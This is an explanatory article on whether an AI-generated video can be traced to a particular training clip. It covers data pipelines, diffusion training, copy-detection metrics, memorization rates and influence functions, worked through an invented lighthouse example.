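# Tracing AI-generated video back to its training footage

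## How video generators use footage and what it means for an output to derive from a clip

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that produces a short video from a written description. Developers train it on millions of captioned clips, and people who shot some of that footage want to know whether a given generated video derives from theirs. Researchers have three kinds of methods for investigating this. Copy detection compares an output with training clips, influence estimation scores how much each clip contributed to an output, and membership inference tests whether a clip was in the training set. These methods test for different things, and "derives from" could refer to any of them.

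Identifying which generator made a video is a separate task, and it does not show which footage the generator's developers used. Existing methods do it fairly well. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues) identified the correct generator among 19 with a mean accuracy of 94.99%. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues) averaged over 90% accuracy on five models, using 20 sample videos and without training a classifier.

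In an invented example, a filmmaker uses a fixed camera on a headland to shoot a 12-second take of a lighthouse in a storm. A white tower with one red band fills the right of the frame, and at the seventh second a wave climbs the rock from the left and breaks over the gallery. She posts the shot online. Two years later, someone asks a commercial generator for a lighthouse in a storm and gets a five-second clip of a white tower with a red band and a wave climbing from the left. The filmmaker thinks the clip came from her shot.

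### From a shot to a training clip

If her shot did go into training, it probably did not go in as she cut it. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which software cuts raw videos into short clips, typically of 10 to 20 seconds at most, and a vision-language model (a network that takes in pictures and writes text) captions each one. Her 12-second lighthouse shot might stay in one piece under that limit. But the model in *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) trained on about 15 million single-shot clips of 5 to 6 seconds, and each training step used a random 5-second window from a clip. A pipeline like that could split her shot into two clips, with the build-up in one and the wave in the other. Since the camera never moves, the two clips would look much alike, and a step that removes near-duplicates could well discard one of them.

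Her name would probably disappear too. Alibaba's Wan team machine-generated new captions for every image and video in its dataset because the original web text described too little of what they showed (*Wan*, 2025). The team also cropped out the watermarks and logos it detected. A credit in a clip's title or a mark in its corner is therefore a poor way to trace an output back to that clip.

The shot may also have failed a filter. The Wan team's least compute-intensive checks, for things like blur, on-screen text and overexposure, removed about half of the initial data, and a later stage excluded shaky amateur footage. *VidaForge* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions, presents a pipeline that records every such decision. It cut 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips and kept 352,000 after filtering and deduplication. (It is not clear that filtering this heavily helps.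 Small models trained briefly on a mixture of kept and rejected clips scored slightly higher than models trained on the kept clips alone.) A company can therefore have the lighthouse shot in its pool of downloaded video without having trained on it.

### What training does with the clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, networks that are trained to remove noise from data and make new videos by starting from pure noise. In training, an encoder network first compresses each clip into a latent, a compact grid of numbers from which a matching decoder can redraw the video. Wan's encoder shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. This reduces 81 frames at 1280 × 720, about five seconds of video, from some 224 million colour values to 4.8 million numbers. The decoder fills in fine detail as it redraws the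 video, so even a model that had stored a clip's latent perfectly would produce a re-rendering of the clip, not the original pixels.

The training program then mixes random noise into the latent, and the network has to predict the noise. Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Attribution for Video Generation*, write the mixing step as

$$z_t = \alpha_t h + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $h$ is the latent, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and the randomly drawn step $t$ sets how much of each goes into the mix. The network, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the caption $c$ and the step $t$, and returns a prediction of $\epsilon$. The denoising loss for a clip $v$ is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over steps and noise draws:

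$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; v, c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right]$$

If one of the 4.8 million numbers has a true value of 0.5, the noise is 1.0, and the mixing weights are 0.8 for signal and 0.6 for noise, the network receives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. If it predicts noise of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01. Subtracting the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean value, (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is close to 0.5. The program adjusts all the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then moves on to other clips. When the noise is heavy, the network has almost nothing but the caption to work from, and it can do well only if its weights already encode what videos with such captions tend to look like.

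Training minimizes the average of this loss over the whole dataset, so one clip among 15 million has one fifteen-millionth of the weight. Extra copies of the clip multiply its weight. Fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller chosen set, also gives each clip in that set more weight. *Conditional Residual Prediction* ends training with fine-tuning on half a million high-quality videos, where each clip has thirty times the weight it had before.

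Many recent systems use flow matching, a variant in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise to data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, lists HunyuanVideo, Step-Video-T2V, Goku and Wan among them. In Wan's version, the mix is $z_t = t h + (1-t)\epsilon$ and the target is $h - \epsilon$. Since $\epsilon = z_t - t(h - \epsilon)$, the predicted velocity gives the predicted noise, and the squared noise error is $t^2$ times the squared velocity error. The two losses therefore differ in how heavily they weight each noise level. For tracing, the two kinds of model can be treated alike, and Wu and colleagues make the same point about methods that use the loss's gradients.

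To generate a video, the program starts with random noise and runs the network on it repeatedly with the user's prompt, removing a little of the predicted noise each time, then decodes the result. It doesn't open any training files while doing this. Whatever a training clip contributed is mixed with the contributions of all the other training data across billions of weights, and no log records which clips influenced an output.

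### Photographs in the mix, and datasets nobody outside can search

Much of a video generator's training data consists of still images. Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes training on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images, with each image treated as a one-frame video. Captioned images are easier to gather in quantity than video and cover more concepts and styles. Good video costs more to collect, as *Goku* (2025) notes, and is slow to train on, which is why the Wan team began with low-resolution images alone and added video later. *ContentV* (2025) found that image data improved the look of its videos but weakened the movement. The filmmaker therefore has to consider images as well as videos as possible sources. The tower and its red band may come from tourists' photographs, and the wave from somebody else's video of a pier.

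For most leading models, she cannot look up whether her shot was in the training set. Zheng and colleagues found that developers describe their training recipes only at a high level. The Wan team, more open than most, names its sources only as internal copyrighted material and publicly accessible data. Companies cite trade secrecy as the reason. xAI, which sued to block a California disclosure law, called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Exposure to copyright claims is presumably another reason.

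The disclosure laws do not help her much. California's AB 2013 requires a summary on 12 topics but does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as the newsletter Popular AI pointed out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that the company's data include audiovisual content and may include copyrighted material, but it names no work. The European Union also requires a public summary, but the template asks for sizes only within broad ranges and limits detail to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Firefly Video Model 2 accordingly lists more than a billion images and "10,000 to 1 million hours of video".

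Some video datasets are open. *LAION-BVD* (2026) documents 80 million videos, averaging ten minutes each, found through links in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A person can search a dataset like this for a particular upload, but a match would not show whether a commercial generator used that video if its developers have not disclosed their training data.

### Three claims that come apart

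When a filmmaker says that a generated video derives from her shot, she could mean that it resembles her shot (copying), that her shot was in the training set (membership), or that the video would have come out differently without her shot (counterfactual dependence).

Copying is a relation between two videos, so anyone who has both can check for it without access to the model. Researchers usually measure it by embedding similarity. A separate network turns each frame or video into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the filmmaker's shot, (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the generated video and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for a film of a calm harbour. All three lists have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products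 of matching entries. The shot scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the generated video and 0.48 with the harbour film. Real lists are far longer, and the score depends on which features the embedding network was built to detect. A network that mostly detects subject matter will give any two videos of stormy lighthouses a high score. A high score shows that two videos are alike but not why, so "copying" is too strong a word for what it measures.

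Membership means that the clip was in the training dataset. Testing for counterfactual dependence means comparing the real model with a hypothetical one trained on the same data minus the clip, using the same prompt and starting noise. If the generated video comes out much the same, it did not depend on the clip. A difference of a few pixels does not show dependence, because removing any clip shifts the weights a little, and so does reshuffling the order of training.

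Suppose the filmmaker's shot was in the training set, and she generates a thousand lighthouse videos, none of which looks like it. Despite the shot's membership in the training set, the videos don't copy it and almost certainly don't depend on it in any meaningful way. Most training clips are probably in this position, because each one accounts for so little of the loss.

Now suppose her shot never reached the developers, but forty other people's footage of the same tower did, along with a few hundred photographs. The generated video may still match her composition closely, with the tower on the right and the wave coming from the left, because visitors film from the same headland and the tower and rock don't move. Embedding similarity would then be high, even though her clip was not a member of the training set and the output does not depend on it.

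An output can copy a training clip without depending on it if the training set also contains a duplicate. Suppose the set included both the filmmaker's upload and a fan account's repost of the shot with a border and altered colours, and the generator reproduces the shot almost frame for frame. If her upload is removed and the model is retrained, it still reproduces the shot, because the repost is enough. The output therefore does not depend on her clip. By the same reasoning it does not depend on the repost either, though it plainly depends on the pair. Deduplication makes this rarer without ruling it out. When VidaForge compares whole-video embeddings, it first keeps up to 20 of the best clips in a group of lookalikes, then drops another only if its cosine similarity to one of those reaches 0.95, so a repost at 0.93 stays in the set.

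An output's dependence on a clip is hardest to notice when the output doesn't copy the clip. Suppose a filmmaker's clip is one of only a handful in the training set that show a storm wave climbing a vertical wall. Somebody generates a video of a harbour wall in bright sunshine, and the wave climbs it convincingly. A model trained without her clip would have shown the wave rolling over as if on a beach. The wave's movement depends on her clip, but the two videos look nothing alike, so a search for similar clips wouldn't find hers.

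By definition, an output can depend on a clip's presence in the training set only if the clip was there. But this applies to a particular file. If the training set included a fan's repost but not the filmmaker's own upload, the generated video might still have looked quite different had she never shot the footage. Anyone asking whether an output derives from a clip therefore has to say whether they mean the file or the footage in it, and rights holders will usually mean the footage.

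### Scores and errors

Tests for copying or membership produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Suppose researchers run a membership test on nine clips, knowing which ones were in the training data. The four members score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the five non-members score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the test flags every clip that scores 6 or above, it catches three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 9 lowers the false positive rate to zero but also lowers the true positive rate to 25%.

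AUC summarizes a test's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The four members and five non-members here form 20 pairs. The member with a score of 9 is above all five non-members, those with 7 and 6 are each above four, and the one with 3 is above two. Members therefore score higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUC of 75%.

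AUC can make a test look better than it is. This test's AUC is well above chance, but at a threshold that produces no false positives, it misses three out of four training clips. The zero false positive rate is also weak evidence because it was measured on only five clips. A test that wrongly flags 10% of non-training clips would make no errors on five of them 59% of the time. Showing that the rate is really low takes a large number of clips that were certainly not in the training set. Low rates matter because people will run these tests on many clips. If a stock agency checks 10,000 clips that the developer never used, it should expect a test with a 1% false positive rate to flag about 100 of them, and each would look like evidence that the developer had trained on the agency's footage.

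## When a generated video copies a training clip

Researchers first found diffusion models copying their training data in still images. In 2023, as Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026) recount in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, Carlini and colleagues extracted near-verbatim copies of training images by generating a great many images and screening them for matches. Somepalli and colleagues found that a non-trivial fraction of generated images replicated particular training images in part or in full. Attacks have since become more efficient. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers each generation towards images on which the model's prediction error is unusually low, as it tends to be for training examples. It recovered hundreds of training images within 131,072 attempts on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 and some smaller models, which is still fewer than one new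 training image per hundred attempts.

In *Frame by Familiar Frame*, Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024) studied copying in generated video. They adapted Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), a network that gives an image and its altered copies nearly the same embedding, to compare whole clips. On UCF-101, a small public collection of videos of people performing 101 kinds of action, an exact copy scored 1, a mirrored copy 0.97, a cropped copy 0.90, a rotated copy 0.86 and an unrelated clip 0.08. They then trained one kind of video model on subsets of UCF-101. With 100 training clips, its outputs scored 0.95 against the training data, and with 1,000 clips they still scored 0.83. By contrast, an image model trained on 1,000 single frames was already generating new images.

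For most of the other models, Rahman and colleagues scored demonstration clips from the developers' websites. These clips showed that copying happens but gave little evidence of how often, because they were hand-picked.

### Scoring a match in appearance

The measure that Rahman and colleagues used, VSSCD, joins the embeddings of a video's frames into one long list and takes the cosine between the lists of two videos. If both videos have $N$ frames and each frame's list has length 1, this works out to the average similarity of frames at the same position:

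$$\text{VSSCD}(G,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(G_i),\phi(T_i)\big)$$

$G_i$ and $T_i$ are the $i$-th frames of the generated and the training video, and $\phi$ is the SSCD network. A copy that starts partway through the training shot will score badly. In the invented example below, the generated video reproduces the lighthouse shot but begins one frame into it.

| Similarity | Training frame 1 | Training frame 2 | Training frame 3 |
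|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frame 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Generated frame 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Generated frame 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

VSSCD averages the diagonal, (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.32, and misses the copy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, proposed taking the best match anywhere in the table, which here is 0.90:

$$\text{GSSCD}(G,T) = \max_{i,j}\ \text{SSCD}(G_i, T_j)$$

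The formula reflects a different definition of copying. Chen and colleagues count a generated video as a copy if any one of its frames replicates a training frame, because a single frame of somebody's face is already a privacy problem. The formula also works when the training item is a photograph.

To test the two measures, researchers generated 1,000 videos with ModelScope, an early open text-to-video model, and had people label each one as a copy or not. The labelers could see the corresponding training video and its caption. GSSCD reached an AUC of 0.995 against the human labels, and VSSCD reached 0.974. The gap was wider on F1, where GSSCD scored 0.919 and VSSCD scored 0.814. F1 combines the share of flagged videos that are copies with the share of copies that get flagged.

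These are good results for judging whether two given videos look like the same footage, which is the question the labelers answered. Someone who has only a suspicious output has to search the whole dataset, and taking the maximum similarity over all frame pairs makes that harder. Two 16-frame clips give 256 frame pairs, so a search through 10 million clips compares about 2.6 billion pairs, and some will score high by accident. For instance, if the generated video and a training clip both contain a plain black frame, GSSCD is exactly 1, because identical frames have identical embeddings.

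Chen and colleagues count a video as a copy if its SSCD score is above 0.4, while work on images often uses 0.5, as *Broken Memories* (2026) does. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) measured an average SSCD of 0.875 on prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce an image verbatim, and 0.206 on the same prompts after a fix that weakens the prompt's influence on the image. A verbatim copy easily clears either threshold, so the choice between them determines what counts as a copy among partial and loose matches, which are the ones people would dispute.

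### Scoring a match in movement

A model might also reuse how something moves while changing how it looks. Rahman and colleagues tested for this indirectly. They had a model predict the rest of a video from its first frame, then repeated the test with that frame flipped, cropped, rotated, shifted or partly covered. They scored the results by Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how far a set of generated videos is from real ones, so lower is better. On UCF-101 the distance was 668 with the original frames and between 806 and 942 with the altered ones. They concluded that the model had memorized motion. But a model may do worse on rotated frames because it has seen few of them, and Chen and colleagues objected that fidelity depends on much besides movement.

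Their own measure compares movement directly. A network called RAFT takes two consecutive frames and estimates the optical flow, an arrow for every pixel showing where it goes next. For flow $i$ of the generated video and flow $j$ of the training video, Chen and colleagues take the cosine between the two arrows at each pixel $p$ and average over the whole $H \times W$ frame:

$$\bar S_{ij} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p}\frac{f^{g}_i(p)\cdot f^{t}_j(p)}{\lVert f^{g}_i(p)\rVert\,\lVert f^{t}_j(p)\rVert}$$

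Arrows of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25 = 0.96. Arrows of (3, 4) and (6, 8) give 1, although the second pixel moves twice as fast, so the measure compares directions and ignores speed. One pair of flows could agree by chance, and the final score, optical flow similarity over $k$ steps, therefore takes the best run of $k$ consecutive flows:

$$\text{OFS-}k = \max_{i,j}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\bar S_{i+n,\,j+n}$$

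On its own this works poorly, because a great deal of footage moves in the same dull ways. If two cameras pan left across two different cities, every arrow in both videos points the same way. So Chen and colleagues added a filter with two rules. They throw out flows whose average arrow is very short, since hardly anything is moving. They also sort the arrows of a flow by direction and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram,

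$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the share of arrows pointing in direction $\theta$. In a pure pan all the arrows fall into one bin and the entropy is 0. If they spread evenly over eight bins it is $\log 8$, about 2.08. Flows with low entropy count as pans and drop out.

With human labels again as the standard, OFS-3 had an AUC of 0.758 without the filter and 0.974 with it, and the filter raised F1 from 0.633 to 0.870. Chen and colleagues tried runs of one to four flows and picked three because it scored best on the labeled videos. Picking it this way slightly inflates the result, but the four AUCs lie between 0.954 and 0.974, so the length of the run matters much less than the filter.

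### How often older models copied

Chen and colleagues then ran both measures on five open models. Four make video from text and were trained at least partly on WebVid-10M, a public set of captioned clips. The fifth, RaMViD, was trained on UCF-101 and takes no prompt. The threshold for copying was a score above 0.4 for content (GSSCD) and above 0.5 for motion (OFS-3).

| Model | Training data compared | Content copied | Motion copied |
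|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| ModelScope | LAION (images) | 15.4% | not applicable |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.8% | 19.3% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.9% | 22.7% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.0% | 23.8% |

The table's rate of one copy in five ModelScope videos comes from prompts that Chen and colleagues chose to provoke copying. They embedded the WebVid clips with a video-recognition network, found the most heavily duplicated ones, and used the captions of those clips, 500 in all, as prompts. For the image comparison, they used prompts already known to trigger copies in image generators. The rates are for the worst few hundred prompts for copying that they could find among some 10 million, and don't measure how often copying happens in ordinary use. RaMViD's 45% rate comes from 1,000 videos generated without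 prompts, but that model was trained on a tiny dataset.

The rates are still useful for comparing models. VideoCrafter1 and LaVie both trained on private data as well as WebVid, yet LaVie copied WebVid clips about five times as often, so extra data by itself did not prevent copying. The rates leave out any copying of the private data, which outsiders could not check. The ModelScope row for LAION is also surprising. ModelScope was built on Stable Diffusion, and it reproduced photographs that Stable Diffusion had learned. Rahman and colleagues had recommended building on an image generator to reduce copying. This did reduce copying of videos in their tests, but it also carried over the image generator's memorized pictures.

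Around 20% of the VideoCrafter models' videos matched training clips in motion, and around 4% matched in content, so most of the videos with matching movement did not match in appearance. Either the models copy movements without copying the images, which a filmmaker would never find by eye, or the measure counts movements that many clips share as matches.

### No rates for current models

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no comparable copying rate for any video generator released in 2025 or 2026. Measuring copying requires the training clips, which the developers of CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan have not disclosed, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *VidLeaks*. Image research also still uses old models. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests on 500 memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 219 for v2.0.

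For newer systems, the evidence comes from journalism and case studies. The Washington Post made hundreds of videos with OpenAI's Sora and got close imitations of Netflix shows, video games and studio logos, often from requests as plain as "universal studios intro", according to Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*. Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025), in *Bob's Confetti*, gave Google's Veo 3 altered song lyrics and got scenes in the style of the song's real music video, though the prompt didn't describe them. Both results are hard to explain unless the models were trained on similar material. But nobody matched an output to a training clip, and imitating the look of a series is much weaker evidence of copying than reproducing a shot from it. In the feed of Sora 2, 404 Media found "a pixel-perfect scene from the Simpsons that doesn't actually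 exist". A viewer could easily mistake it for footage from an episode, but a search of every episode would find no source.

These systems probably copy single clips less often than ModelScope did, if only because their training sets are larger and their developers filter duplicates. This is a guess based on the causes of copying, which are better understood than how often it happens.

### Why a model stores a clip

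Duplication is the best-known cause of copying, which is why Chen and colleagues looked for duplicated clips. Extra copies give a clip more weight in the training loss, so reproducing it exactly lowers the loss more. The effect depends on the captions, though. *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* found that duplicating images along with their captions led to memorization, while duplicating only the images had no such effect or even reduced memorization. When the same image has many different captions, no single prompt is strongly tied to it.

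This is a problem for video now that models write the captions. Ten reposts of one storm clip might once have had ten different titles, but a captioning model is likely to describe them all in much the same way. Any reposts that deduplication misses would then enter training as repeated footage with near-identical captions, the combination that led to copying in images.

Captions also affect copying. In the experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, models trained without text often copied nothing, while models trained with text commonly did copy. If a caption is specific enough, the model can learn to tie it to one training example. Part of the effect may come from the text encoder. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces some copying to the end-of-prompt marker and the filler that pads short prompts to a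 fixed length. Masking part of the filler greatly reduced copying without retraining. Video generators with a different text encoder may not have this problem.

RaMViD has no captions but had the highest content rate in the table, so captions can't explain its copying. The likely cause is its small dataset, given how slowly similarity fell as Rahman and colleagues went from 100 clips to 1,000. Starting from a pretrained model reduces copying. When they trained a model on UCF-101 from scratch, its outputs scored 0.74 for similarity to the training clips. When they fine-tuned all of a WebVid-pretrained model on UCF-101, the score was 0.47, and fine-tuning only the layers that handle time lowered it to 0.30.

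Whether a diffusion model copies its training data depends partly on how long it trains. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire et al., 2025) distinguishes the point in training when a model starts to make good new samples from the later point when it starts to reproduce its training examples. The first hardly changes with the size of the dataset, but the second comes later in proportion to the number of examples. If memorization sets in after 10,000 training steps on 1,000 images, for example, it would take about 100,000 steps on 10,000 images, while good samples would appear as early as before. A developer who stops training between the two points gets a model that generalizes, even if the network is large enough to store the whole dataset.

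If each step uses the same number of examples, a delay proportional to the size of the dataset means that memorization begins after training has used each example roughly the same number of times. This fits the other causes, since a duplicated clip is used more often than other clips, and a clip in a small fine-tuning set reaches that number in fewer steps. For a current generator, it also suggests looking for memorized clips among those chosen for the last stage of training.

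### Catching copying while the model runs

One method does without the training set altogether. Most generators run the network twice at each denoising step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

The scale $s$ is often around 7. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes outputs follow the prompt more closely. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noticed that the term in brackets is unusually large when an image generator is about to reproduce a training image. An ordinary prompt fits many pictures and only nudges the random starting noise towards one of them, whereas a memorized prompt has to pull hard to bring every starting point to the same picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) works out exactly how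 this pull at one step affects the model's next prediction.

Chen and colleagues adapted the signal to video. For content, they compute the size of the difference separately in each frame $i$ and keep the largest:

$$m_{\text{cont}} = \max_i \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z^i_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z^i_t,\varnothing,t)\big\rVert$$

If a frame had only three numbers, with predictions of (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) with the prompt and (0.3, −0.2, −0.4) without it, the difference would be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has size 1. The motion signal applies the same comparison to the change from each frame to the next. Suppose the prompt shifts one number by 0.5 in two consecutive frames. The content signal is 0.5, but the motion signal is 0 because the prompt shifted both frames equally and didn't affect the change between them. If the shifts are 0.5 and −0.5, the motion signal is 1.

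The content signal had an AUC of 0.978 and the motion signal 0.933 when averaged over all 50 denoising steps, which took about 35 seconds per video. After a single step, which takes 0.7 seconds, the AUCs were 0.892 and 0.814, so a developer could stop most copies before the video is generated. Newer signals may do better on images. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) bases its safeguard on a different measure. Its outputs were significantly less similar to the memorized images than those from the method of Wen and colleagues, and they followed the prompt equally well.

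The detector is less useful to the filmmaker. It gives one number per prompt, and a high number means that the prompt strongly constrains the output, but the number doesn't identify a training clip. A model like Wan has open weights but an undisclosed training set, so someone could run the detector, find a prompt that produces nearly the same lighthouse every time, and still have no way to tell whose footage it came from. Only the company can run the detector on a closed commercial service, because outsiders never see the noise predictions.

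### Look-alikes

Identifying a generated video's source depends on its resemblance to training clips, which is easy to measure in easy cases. Rahman and colleagues tested their similarity scores on altered copies and random unrelated clips. Chowdhury and Tonmoy report 99.6% accuracy for a detector of copyrighted characters, but the test videos without those characters showed different, invented ones. Disputes will be about videos that fall between a clear copy and an unrelated clip.

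If another visitor stood three metres from the filmmaker and recorded the same wave, the two recordings would share the tower, the light, the sky and the timing of the splash. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a score for a pair like this, so we don't know whether it would be above 0.4. A cautious examiner would measure it. If the generated video scores 0.62 against the filmmaker's clip, and the other visitor's recording scores 0.60 against the same clip, the 0.62 is not evidence of whose footage the model learned from. If the generated video scores 0.92, it has reproduced something particular to her recording, such as her exact framing or the pattern of droplets on the lens. If no second recording exists, the examiner would have to use other footage from the same headland.

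In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) froze the open video generator CogVideoX-2b, attached a small extra input, and trained only that input until the model reproduced one target clip from every random start. The scene and its characteristic movement, such as the direction in which a car drove or clouds drifted, settled early, while the appearance still varied between random starts and became exact only at the end. They measured this order carefully only for images, where the picture's meaning settled about 20 times sooner than its surface detail. The video result rests on examples. If scene and movement are what a model picks up first and supplies most readily from general knowledge, then a match on "storm, tower, wave from the left" is weak evidence of copying, and a match in surface detail is much stronger.

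The same experiment shows that a generated video can reproduce a clip because of the input rather than the model. The weights of CogVideoX never changed, so any details of the clip that were new to the model came from the input. A user can do something similar by uploading a still. Chowdhury and Tonmoy distinguish copying training data from copying a reference image that the user supplied, and they built their detector for the second kind. Anyone who wants to blame the training set for a lighthouse that matches the filmmaker's first needs to know whether the user gave the generator a frame of her shot, and it may be impossible to tell from the finished video alone.

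Re-uploaded footage causes the opposite problem, too many true matches. Stock clips circulate on many sites and in many datasets. Wang and colleagues mention in *VidLeaks* that the dataset host Hugging Face took down a large collection of clips made for the Open-Sora project after a request from the stock site Pexels. On Rahman and colleagues' scale, a mirrored copy scores 0.97 and a cropped one 0.90 against the original. A generated video that resembles one copy will resemble them all, and the highest-scoring copy may just have the compression or crop that suits the measure. A similarity search can therefore identify the footage with some confidence, but not which file the developer downloaded. A watermark in the output narrows the source to a library, which may hold millions of clips.

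The existing measures look weakest on generic movement. Chen and colleagues' filter removes pans and near-still shots, but it lets through shots from a camera moving steadily forward. In these shots every flow arrow points outward from the middle of the frame, so the arrows cover all directions evenly and the entropy is as high as it can be. Two such shots, one down a forest path and one along a hotel corridor, have outward arrows at nearly every pixel. Going by the formulas, they would score close to 1 and be counted as copied motion. Slow zooms give the same pattern. Some of the 20-odd percent in the table is presumably generic movement like this, though Chen and colleagues do not break the figure down.

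A fixed camera causes a different problem. In the lighthouse shot, most of the picture is rock and sky, and only the wave moves much. Because the cosine ignores length, a pixel that moves by a hundredth of its width counts as much as one in the crest of the wave. If the wave fills a fifth of the frame and matches perfectly, while the arrows elsewhere point at random, the score is about 0.2, well under the threshold of 0.5. Some of the partly still scenes that Chen and colleagues show scored above 0.85, but those were close copies overall. The greater concern is a wave copied from one clip into a different setting.

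Distinctive movement, such as choreography, might be easier to trace than waves, but it may also be rarer in generated videos. In The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), reporters asked the leading platforms for particular dances, and none of the videos showed the dance requested. A model that cannot generate a named dance on request may still reproduce one dancer's turn when a prompt happens to match the caption of her clip, and someone would need her clip, or a recording of the same dance, to notice the copying.

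## Influence functions: estimating a training example's effect on an output

A similarity score cannot show whether the lighthouse video depended on the filmmaker's clip. Retraining the generator without the clip would test this directly, but testing every clip in a set of 15 million would take 15 million training runs. An influence function instead uses the existing model to estimate the effect of removing a clip from the training data. Statisticians devised the technique in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation changes a fitted result, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

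### From a clip's weight to an output's loss

Write $\ell_k(\theta)$ for a model's loss on training example $k$, which for a diffusion model is the denoising loss. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over all $N$ examples, $\bar\ell(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \ell_k(\theta)$. Removing an example outright is hard to analyse, so the derivation starts by giving example $k$ a tiny amount of extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The best weights are now those that minimize $\bar\ell(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$. Call them $\theta(\varepsilon)$. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

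$$\nabla\bar\ell(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The gradient $\nabla\ell_k$ is the push that example $k$ exerts on the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights much less in directions where the average loss curves steeply than in directions where it is flat, because moving them in a steep direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

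Example $k$ has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing it corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/N$ and shifts the weights by $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)$. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the model's loss on an output $x$ gives the influence score:

$$I(k,x)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\ell_x(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*)$$

The score predicts how much the loss on $x$ would rise if example $k$ were removed from training, so a positive score means the example helped the model produce $x$ and a negative score means it hindered it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to an example.

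The formula does not depend on whether example $k$ was in the training set. For a clip the developers never used, the score estimates the effect that adding it would have had, with the sign reversed. A high score for the filmmaker's clip is therefore not evidence that the clip was in the training set.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose the training set is the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$ whose loss on an example $z$ is $(\theta-z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Without the 10, it would be 2.

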